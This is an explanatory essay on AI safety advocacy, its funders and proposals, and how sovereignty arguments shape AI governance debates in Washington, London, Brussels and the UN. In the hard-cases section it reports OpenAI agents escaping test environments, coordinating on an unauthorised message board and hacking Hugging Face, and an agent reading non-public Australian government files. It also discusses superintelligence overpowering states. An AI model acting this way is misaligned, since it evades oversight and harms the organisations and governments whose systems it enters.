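# AI safety advocacy, national sovereignty and the lobbying of Western governments

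## Who the safety advocates are and what they ask of governments

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade governments to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Such catastrophes include biological and cyber attacks that AI makes easier, and the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. Safety advocates, the organisations and individuals who do this work, disagree about how likely these outcomes are and what governments should do. They mostly agree that the concern is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They also tend to take their case to the same few capitals, Washington, London and Brussels, although many of the rules they want would work only if they were binding worldwide.

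### The organisations and their money

Some of these organisations do little public campaigning. GovAI, a research institute with offices in London, produces analysis for governments and AI companies and trains people to work inside them. A record 74 people took its three-month fellowship in 2025, when it ran in Washington for the first time as well as in London. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its alumni went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which concentrates on placing staff, opened in Washington in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). A notice at Rutgers University describes its fellowships, which pay people to spend one or two years in executive branch offices, congressional offices and think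 tanks.

The campaigning groups openly try to influence legislators and the public. The best resourced is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Campbell, California, with about 35 full-time staff across the United States and Europe. ControlAI lobbies parliamentarians from London. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers to demand a halt to frontier development. The student activist Sneha Revanur founded Encode, an American group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, spent most of its history on technical research and now focuses on drafting treaties to stop the development of superintelligence. These kinds of work overlap, because ControlAI also has lawyers drafting bills and GovAI's researchers advise the officials whom the campaigners petition.

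Nearly all of them depend on donations, and a few donors supply most of the money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of what the listed funders gave, and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The bulletin's totals are often best guesses, include some double counting, and cover technical research as well as advocacy. Jaan Tallinn, the co-creator of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $35 million in 2025 and whose priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. The bulletin also lists the OpenAI Foundation, which expects to spend $250 million on AI resilience in 2026. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the company's success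 would help pay for efforts to guard against its own products.

The same donors recur in the accounts of individual organisations. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* adds up $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from US tax filings for 2022 to 2024. Of this, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, and another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the filings need not name. GovAI and MIRI have each had several grants from Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, and Tallinn has also supported MIRI. Tallinn co-founded FLI too, as SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) notes, though FLI's largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network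 Ethereum. Technology fortunes, most of them American, therefore fund much of the advocacy. This raises suspicion about whom the advocates answer to, but does not settle the question.

### From testing to a ban

The mildest proposals would require a developer to let outsiders test its most capable models, to publish what it finds and to report serious incidents. One example is the Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed in the US Congress in July 2026. A stronger Senate bill, from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, would impose a legal duty of care on developers and let the government block the release of an unsafe model, according to a September opinion piece in Common Dreams. In Britain, ControlAI asks for binding regulation of only the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians support its *Campaign Statement*, and the group has given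 the Prime Minister's office a complete draft bill.

A negotiated slowdown goes further, because it would limit what a developer may build even when nothing has yet gone wrong. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, its plan is for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would scale up slowly in view of one another. Each developer fears that a rival will use any pause to overtake it, so a promise to slow down is worth little unless others can check it. Kokotajlo would require every AI researcher to post information on training runs to a database that academics, auditors and competitors could watch in real time. The group recommends the plan although it knows that a gridlocked Congress and a hostile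 US-China relationship stand in the way.

The most far-reaching demand is a ban on superintelligence, usually understood as AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 3 September 2026 that would ban it permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safeguards. Companies that broke the law could be forced to close, and individual developers could face 20 years in prison. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt argues that Britain should lead an international moratorium because it has helped to negotiate arms treaties and already has a respected testing institute.

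Proposals to ban superintelligence differ in how long the ban would last and what it would make illegal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed FLI's call for a prohibition, says it is not a ban in the usual sense, since developers could proceed once they had shown adequate safety. The Sanders-Casar bill makes no such allowance for superintelligence itself. Supporters of a worldwide prohibition have also not yet agreed on a definition of superintelligence. FLI defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than "all tasks". A bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented in September 2026 defines it, as Common Dreams reported, as a system "that could disempower state authorities". This definition is based on political effect, so a model could in principle meet it while remaining worse than people at many other tasks.

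### The public statements, 2023 to 2026

The open letters show that the advocates' demands have sharpened over time. In March 2023 FLI asked for a six-month halt on AI training, which Silicon Valley ignored, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a single sentence calling the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked governments for no specific action, which probably made it easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, among the signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities.

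Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. Its signatories urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. The French Center for AI Safety in Paris, a research centre at Berkeley and The Future Society, which advises governments on AI, led the work. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported support from more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations at the launch, and both lists have since grown by at least a quarter. The call offers examples, such as a prohibition on giving AI authority over nuclear launches, but endorses no specific line and leaves the definitions to diplomats and scientists.

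Its signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, the Paradigm Initiative (a digital rights group that began in Nigeria), a Bangladeshi network of radio NGOs, Gambia Participates, and several Chinese institutes, which suggests the movement is not purely Western. But signing a text gives much less influence than deciding what it says, and the lead organisers were in Europe and the United States.

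On 22 October 2025 FLI released a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and more than 50,000 people had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. FLI also published a poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complaining that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it approved and adding "We did", although the poll covered only Americans.

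Employees of frontier AI companies joined the advocates in 2026 with a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", which the programmer Simon Willison dates to 28 July. It soon had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories expect AI to automate AI research and fear that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control. They asked only the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace development, and did not yet ask for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter soft-pedalling by people who think their work might end civilisation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces both the letter and Soares's criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the letter was about as strong as so many signatories would accept.

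On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slowing AI development. In 2023 he had seen little sense in this, because models were then too weak to do much harm or to teach researchers much about their failures. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports his argument that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could cut the risk substantially. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sets out the three steps of his proposal. Outside evaluators would first get the same access as employees, frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, and only then would coordination extend to other countries, including authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support, while their companies kept investing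 in stronger models. President Trump wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Where frontier AI is built

The advocates choose which capitals to lobby according to where the AI industry is. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts "notable" models using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. American institutions contributed to 50 of those released in 2025, Chinese ones to 30 and South Korean ones to five. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model, so these figures probably overstate the smaller producers' role at the frontier. When the commentator Dror Poleg added up the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

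Computing capacity is even more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records in its October 2026 estimates that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips, and some 18 per cent elsewhere. The Chinese figure is the least certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

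Countries' shares of AI computing power differ slightly when counted by owner rather than location, because a data centre in one country may belong to a company from another. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. So even the 18 per cent located outside the two leading countries is not all under local control. A government in Nairobi or Brasília can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but it has no frontier developer to inspect or large training run to stop.

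### Who gets a say

Writers on AI governance use two overlapping terms for the countries outside this duopoly. The Global South means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and most of Asia and Oceania; some authors prefer "Global Majority", because most people live there. China describes itself as a member, though its position in AI is much closer to America's than to Kenya's. A middle power is a country with substantial economic or diplomatic influence that does not lead in frontier AI, such as Britain, Japan, India or Brazil. India and Brazil also belong to the Global South. Nicolas Miailhe, a founder of The Future Society, argues in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* that many middle powers want a say in the standards that will shape their societies but lack the computing power to build rival models. Miailhe proposes that they pool their budgets and researchers,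 partly to strengthen their claim to a place in any system of verification.

They would be claiming legitimacy, the standing of a decision or an institution as rightful. Political scientists use the word in two senses, which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf called input and output legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy if the people it affects had a say in it, and output legitimacy if it serves them well, whoever wrote it. A rule can have one without the other, since a few experts might write an excellent rule that nobody else had agreed to, or a vote of all nations might produce a useless one. FLI's two conditions for lifting its prohibition correspond quite closely to these senses, public buy-in to input legitimacy and scientific consensus to output legitimacy. The statement doesn't specify which public has to buy in.

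The advocates' critics disagree about who should make the rules. Critics in Africa, Asia and Latin America complain that most of the world is left out. They say a few governments, companies and charities are working out rules that will affect everyone, and that a good outcome would not make up for having had no part in the decision. The White House objects that global rules would override national self-government by giving outsiders decisions that belong to a country's elected leaders. Giving the rest of the world more say would strengthen that objection.

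The remaining complaint, which some people who share the advocates' fears also make, is that advocates work against the interests of the countries they lobby. On this view, a government that restrains its own AI companies gives up income, military strength and influence, and if its rivals carry on, its citizens bear those losses and face much the same danger as before.

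## What sovereignty means in arguments about AI

The White House invokes sovereignty when it rejects global rules on AI. ControlAI, a London campaign group, invokes it to argue for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and African governments invoke it when they complain of dependence on foreign technology. Four of the word's several meanings matter in arguments about AI, and a measure that protects a country's sovereignty in one sense can weaken it in another.

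### Four meanings

The oldest meaning is freedom from outside interference. A state is sovereign in this sense if no other state coerces it over matters it has a right to decide for itself. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test in 1986, after Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels. The court ruled that arming them was unlawful intervention but that an American trade embargo was not intervention, so the bar for coercion is quite high. Ahmed Attaf, Algeria's foreign minister, relied on this meaning at the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he said that the UN's new dialogue on AI could succeed only if it respected the sovereignty and territorial integrity of states (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025, automatic transcript).

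Authority to regulate at home is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for the people, companies and machines on its territory. A state can give up some of this authority without suffering interference, for example by signing a treaty that commits it to common standards. Russia's deputy ambassador appealed to this authority when the Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026. He said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by Shang and Tan (2026) for China's Xinhua agency. Authority at home and freedom from interference together make up what lawyers usually call state sovereignty.

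Technological sovereignty is a country's practical ability to use and control key technology without needing foreign permission. It comes in degrees, and a government may have full legal authority over AI but own hardly any chips. Attaf told the Council that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. At the same meeting, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism", in which outsiders control both the technology and the data of the communities it affects most.

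In the last meaning, sovereignty belongs to a people rather than a state. A people governs itself when it decides the rules and aims it lives under, through institutions it can hold to account. Its own government or a company can violate this right. A dictatorship that made its own chips and ignored foreign advice would have a great deal of sovereignty in every other sense but very little in this one. Yoshua Bengio, who briefed the Council in 2025, used the word partly in this sense when he warned against ceding "our collective human and national sovereignty to companies or the models they deploy". A year later Sam Altman, who runs one of those companies, agreed in part. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that labs in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone.

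### The American speeches

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke at the same 2025 meeting as Bengio. He told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, and that a better future depended partly on "the independence and sovereignty of nations". He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. He argued mainly that broad regulation encourages centralisation, which makes the use of AI for tyranny and conquest more likely.

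The UN had done little to deserve this. The General Assembly had just set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither of which can make binding rules. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, called the American account a misrepresentation and said that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). But Kratsios may have been worried about where the talks would lead, and that worry was reasonable. On 21 September 2026, a coalition of twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global oversight body (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). Two days later, Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security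 Council*).

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi between these two appearances, Kratsios (2026) said that a country has "real AI sovereignty" if it owns the best technology available, uses it to benefit its people and decides its own national course. He said complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country because the technology is too complex, and urged governments to adopt the best components now while their own companies work on alternatives. Since he had just described American chips and services as the best in the world, this amounts in practice to advice to buy American. He offered finance from four US agencies and a new World Bank fund, and Peace Corps volunteers to help with installation. He promised that American companies would build the infrastructure and the buyer would own it.

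This definition leaves out the condition that matters most to Mohamud and Attaf, that a country should not need foreign permission. A government could meet the definition by owning a data centre full of American chips, yet still need Washington's approval to replace them. Kratsios is right, though, that no country has complete technological sovereignty. Even the United States relies on a Taiwanese company to make its most advanced chips and on a Dutch one for the machines that print them. In practice, countries differ in how easily they could find another supplier and in whether they have anything to withhold in return. Somalia can't bargain in this way because it makes no essential part of the supply chain.

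At a Washington summit on technology supply chains on 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, criticised governments that want to control every layer of the technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he defined as the ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). By this definition, a country is sovereign if it specialises in something its partners want. The idea suits South Korea or the Netherlands quite well, but it offers almost nothing to a country with no research laboratories, and it includes no protection against a partner that stops supplying.

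The administration is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", Helberg said at another event that month, but it was talking to other countries about coordinating their responses to cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* reports that the administration had not yet decided how far to go. By September it was also discussing a system with China for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Washington therefore accepts some international commitments on AI but refuses a standing body with authority over everyone.

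President Trump put this most bluntly at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, in a passage reproduced in *Trump* (2026) on the conservative news site RedState. He added that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Kratsios repeated the message to the Council the next day and gave a democratic reason for it. MeriTalk quotes him: "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf." He then told other governments to do the same for their own people.

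This is a reasonable appeal to self-government, because voters can't remove the officials of an international regulator. It is weaker as an argument against treaties. The US Senate has to approve a treaty, so Americans who join one are also acting through their representatives, as are the people of the twenty countries that asked for an oversight body. The principle also gives other countries a right to govern themselves, which Washington has not always welcomed, as the European Union case below shows. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also complained about American respect for sovereignty, telling the Council that "certain major Powers" were seeking "digital hegemony". In dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he objects to their forcing others to use their technology instead of China's. China has its own technology to sell, so the complaint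 was partly commercial.

### The argument that superintelligence is the real threat

In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". So when Kratsios speaks of "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence", he means ordinary AI, including systems already on sale. Campaigners use the word for something nobody has built yet, which they argue would damage sovereignty more than any regulator could.

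Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, has made the case most directly, in two articles for general readers in 2026. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wrote in September that superintelligence could overpower governments, "undermining the sovereignty of every nation, America included". Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Superintelligence could overpower any state, including the one where its developers built it.
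2. A superintelligence built anywhere would therefore threaten every state.
3. So a state that values its sovereignty should want an international ban.

The first step depends largely on how superintelligence is defined. Miotti describes it as swarms of autonomous systems "powerful enough to outcompete humanity, and which no human can control". On this definition, the claim is true almost automatically, and the dispute moves to whether anyone is likely to build such systems. On the more usual definition, which concerns only cognitive ability, the claim needs evidence. Miotti gives some in a June essay for Persuasion, which quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. This is alarming, particularly as Mythos is not superintelligent. Yet a state also has police,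 soldiers and control of the electricity supply, so breaking into its computers falls short of overpowering it.

A harder objection is that a superintelligence under human control would make its owner stronger. Trump appears to expect something like this, since he told the General Assembly that whoever wins the race "wins". Other countries would have good reason to fear the winner. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that highly capable AI might give a few companies, countries or individuals a strategic advantage on a global scale. The first step is therefore plausible for most of the world whether or not developers can control what they build, but for the leading country it holds only if control fails. This is why Miotti, who wants to persuade Washington, insists that no technical solution is in sight that would let people stay in control of AI much more capable than themselves. The White House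 and ControlAI disagree far more about whether people could keep control than about the value of sovereignty.

The second step is that distance and borders would give no protection. Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that it faced a threat that "does not respect the borders we defend". Some AI dangers would cross borders even without superintelligence. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticises Kratsios for never explaining how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that began with an AI-designed weapon abroad, or from a war that starts because the country losing the race attacks the leader's AI programme. One reply is that countries can defend themselves with their own AI. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the Council that his company had defended itself this way when OpenAI's agents attacked it. But this defence works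 only while the defender's systems are roughly as good as the attacker's, and no other system would match the first superintelligence.

The third step follows from the other two only if a ban would work and would reduce a state's sovereignty less than the danger it removes. In the Persuasion essay, Miotti argues that enforcement is feasible because advanced AI needs scarce chips from a few suppliers and data centres that use as much power as small cities. Such data centres can be found with satellite imagery. The Federation of American Scientists used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

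But a satellite can't show what the chips inside are doing. An inspector who wanted to know whether a company was training a forbidden model or only serving its customers would need access to its machines, records or staff, perhaps in a building also used for military work. This is a serious intrusion on state sovereignty, and it would probably get worse. Miotti expects that better algorithms and smaller hardware may, within a few years, let people build superintelligence with far fewer resources. He gives this as a reason to act quickly, but it is also a reason to expect that a ban would need inspectors at more and smaller sites every year. Kratsios's fear that whoever runs a system of central control will abuse it also applies here, because a worldwide inspectorate for computing would be tempting to abuse.

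Advocates answer that a state is using its sovereignty when it accepts inspectors in return for the right to inspect its rivals, as it does whenever it signs a treaty, and that it can refuse the terms. They also argue that better technology may make inspections less intrusive. Bengio told the Council in 2025 that researchers were working on ways to verify agreements through software and hardware because governments don't trust one another.

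Miotti also answers that his plan needs no global regulator, only "a coalition of strong countries" that ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it. This would reduce outside control over the members but increase it over other countries. The coalition could use export controls and sanctions against countries that had not agreed to its rules (whether it could lawfully use force is a separate question). Those countries would lose some freedom from interference, and their people would have had no vote on the rules. Miotti could reply that they would lose far more to a superintelligence, and he would be right if the danger is as large as he believes. But a government that doubts the danger is that large has no reason to accept the loss of freedom, and its doubts are harder to dismiss when the strong countries judge both the danger and the remedy.

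### Three hard cases

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Suppose an American developer changes how it trains and tests a model to comply, then sells the same version in the United States because one version is cheaper than two (an instance of the Brussels effect). American state sovereignty is intact, because the EU has not coerced the American government and Congress can still pass whatever laws it likes. American technological sovereignty is intact too, because the firm can build a different model for its home market or leave Europe. There is a fairly small harm to Americans' self-government, because they end up with a product that European legislators helped shape. The developer shares the responsibility, since it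 chose to sell one version everywhere. Europeans are in the same position whenever an American company decides how a product will work without asking them.

The US has pressed the EU to drop such rules. Nextgov reports that US officials have warned the EU against further regulation of AI, and that in April 2026 Helberg said in Brussels that the existing rules were driving American companies away and leaving Europe years behind. These warnings are advice, and Helberg could be right about the rules' effects. If Washington backed the warnings with severe penalties, it would be interfering with the authority to regulate at home that Kratsios urged every government to use.

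In the second case, a country runs its public services on a foreign AI system. A ministry might use an American model to assess benefit claims and answer patients' questions, for example. The ministry's own decision reduces the country's technological sovereignty, and the supplier and its government can make use of the resulting dependence. Access can end overnight, as it did for foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 after a US government order. Even while access continues, the supplier restricts how the model can be used. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools would have restricted it more.

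State sovereignty survives in law because the government can still regulate the supplier, though it may hesitate to fine a company it can't replace. If the supplier's government threatened to cut off the service to change the country's policies, that would be interference in the ordinary sense, although a court that excused an embargo might also excuse this. Citizens' self-government also suffers if a company their parliament can't question writes the model's instructions, which affect who receives a benefit. Their own ministry is responsible for much of that, because it bought the system on those terms.

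Kratsios offered a partial remedy in his New Delhi speech when he said that countries could adapt open models to local needs and keep sensitive data within their borders. A country that has a copy of a model can keep running it on its own machines whatever happens abroad, although it will eventually need new chips and newer models. He also made a fair point about the alternative, since a poor country that refuses all foreign systems until it can build its own may leave its people without the service for a very long time.

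In the third case, a company trains a system that might escape human control, but does so within its own country and with its government's approval. On the view that both the American and Russian delegations put to the Council in September 2026, only that government should decide whether the work continues. As long as nothing goes wrong, no foreign state has suffered interference or lost any authority at home.

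International law already limits this freedom by forbidding a state to knowingly let others use its territory to injure another state. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had damaged British warships, because it must have known of them and gave no warning. Recent events also suggest that an AI project might not stay where its developers put it. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to a UN scientific panel cited by the Center on International Cooperation. On the day of the Council's meeting Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and read non-public files. Washington could treat the Hugging Face attack as a domestic matter,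 since the company has its headquarters in New York, but it could hardly treat the Australian intrusion that way.

OpenAI's agent overrode Australia's authority over its own systems, including its right to decide who reads its files. This was not interference in the strict sense, because nobody was trying to coerce Australia. The US government's responsibility is less direct and depends on what it knew and could have prevented.

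A project that might cause a catastrophe harms self-government even before any accident, because the developer and the government that allows the work expose people everywhere to a risk they have not accepted. That includes the host country's own citizens if nobody asked them. But an outside power that demanded to inspect or stop the project would be overriding the host government's authority. Which harm is worse depends on how likely the catastrophe is. If any suspicion justified outside action, powerful states could meddle in almost any country's research, so somebody has to judge when a project is dangerous enough. The White House would leave that judgement to the host government, which may have the most to gain from letting the project continue.

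## The case for starting with Western governments, and the case against

If the host government decides whether a dangerous project may continue, campaigners have an obvious reason to lobby the host, which is usually the United States. Advocates rarely write down their whole case for concentrating on a few rich countries, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most frontier developers fall under US law, so American rules would reach most of the danger where it starts.
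2. A small group of governments can agree faster than a large one.
3. Rules that leading countries make tend to spread to others.
4. Advocates have staff, contacts and legal standing in Washington, London and Brussels.
5. So they should work on those governments first.

The premises support lobbying in different capitals. The first supports lobbying in Washington, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American companies. The third is the main reason to lobby in Brussels, because the EU has few frontier developers but a market that companies don't want to lose. The second and fourth support lobbying in London, since Britain belongs to the small groups in which rich countries negotiate, and ControlAI already has many supporters in the British Parliament.

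The fourth premise is true, but advocates partly made it so. An American can lobby a senator as a constituent but would lobby in Nairobi as a foreigner without a vote. However, advocates' staff and contacts are in Western capitals because donors paid for them there. A small part of Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget would be enough to support Kenyan or Brazilian organisations that have standing with their own governments. So the premise better explains why advocates began in the West than why they should stay there.

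### An objection from GovAI

The other three premises appear in a 2023 post by Sumaya Nur Adan, published shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit by GovAI, one of the organisations working on Western governments. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* is about talks between governments rather than lobbying, and gives three reasons why officials in rich countries prefer exclusive forums such as the G7. A few similar countries reach consensus more easily. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so agreement among them may be enough for now. And what a small group agrees can spread later, as the EU's data protection law did. A global minimum tax also began as a plan of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and grew into a deal among more than 130 countries.

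Adan grants that these reasons have merit, but thinks they neglect what happens later. As AI gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, many more countries will have capabilities that only a few have today, and most rules will then fail without their cooperation. For some dangers, a gap in one country's rules is enough to expose every country, for example if that country lets somebody publish a software tool that helps design biological weapons. She argues that governments that help shape an agreement from the start are more likely to stay committed to it, and that a text written without them may contain terms that put them off and are hard to change.

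She also warns that excluded countries may join a rival coalition. China was already courting them through its Belt and Road investments, and had announced an AI study group within BRICS, the bloc it forms with Brazil, Russia, India, South Africa and others. The excluded countries also have useful expertise, some of it from supplying and labelling the data that AI systems learn from. AI products affect people everywhere, so Adan thinks it is wrong to shut most of the world out of decisions about them. She asks that a substantial share of the early discussions include the Global South, but accepts that great powers sometimes need to talk alone.

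Only the last of these answers is about fairness. The others appeal to the rich countries' own interests, so they depend on facts that anyone can now check.

### China and the open-model gap

The premise about US law has weakened since 2023, because Chinese companies build models close to the frontier and release many of them as open weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run or alter the model. In October 2026, Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index. Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November.

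Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model.

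Three months is at the low end of recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months since January 2026 for general capability, and six to seven months for cyber capability in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with private questions, against four to six on public ones, so open models may be less capable than their public scores suggest. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

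On any of these figures, an American law that kept a dangerous model off the market would delay the danger by months rather than years unless China did something similar. Open models also can't be recalled, because people keep the copies they have saved and the developer can't monitor them. In October Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. Congress can't order Z.ai to test its models before releasing them, and Chinese progress also makes Congress less willing to restrain American companies. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took Moonshot's previous model as evidence that the US can't risk slowing development with excessive regulation.

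A narrower version of the premise still holds. New dangers still tend to appear first in American models, which can give a few months' warning that is useful if defenders act on it. Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones, to the extent that they learn from American models. But if advocates should go where the developers are, they should be in Beijing too. They are mostly absent because they have no access there, which is a matter of convenience and not evidence of where the danger lies.

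Adan's point about other countries is subtler, since very few of them will train a frontier model soon. Their people will gain the ability to use one, but even this takes time. Kimi K3, Moonshot's model from July, fills about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a recommended set-up of 64 or more AI chips to run it, more than most people who download it have. Smaller models are also improving, and Epoch AI found in 2025 that those able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A government with no AI developer to regulate may therefore have people on its territory who can do what only frontier companies could do about a year earlier. If they use a model to commit a crime, the local police and courts have to deal with them, because US law can't do this for them.

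### Whether small groups agree faster

Adan supports her claim about early inclusion with two treaties that rich countries negotiated mostly among themselves, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA). Both failed, and she writes that they "seemingly faltered" because being excluded made other countries mistrustful. There is only limited historical evidence for this explanation.

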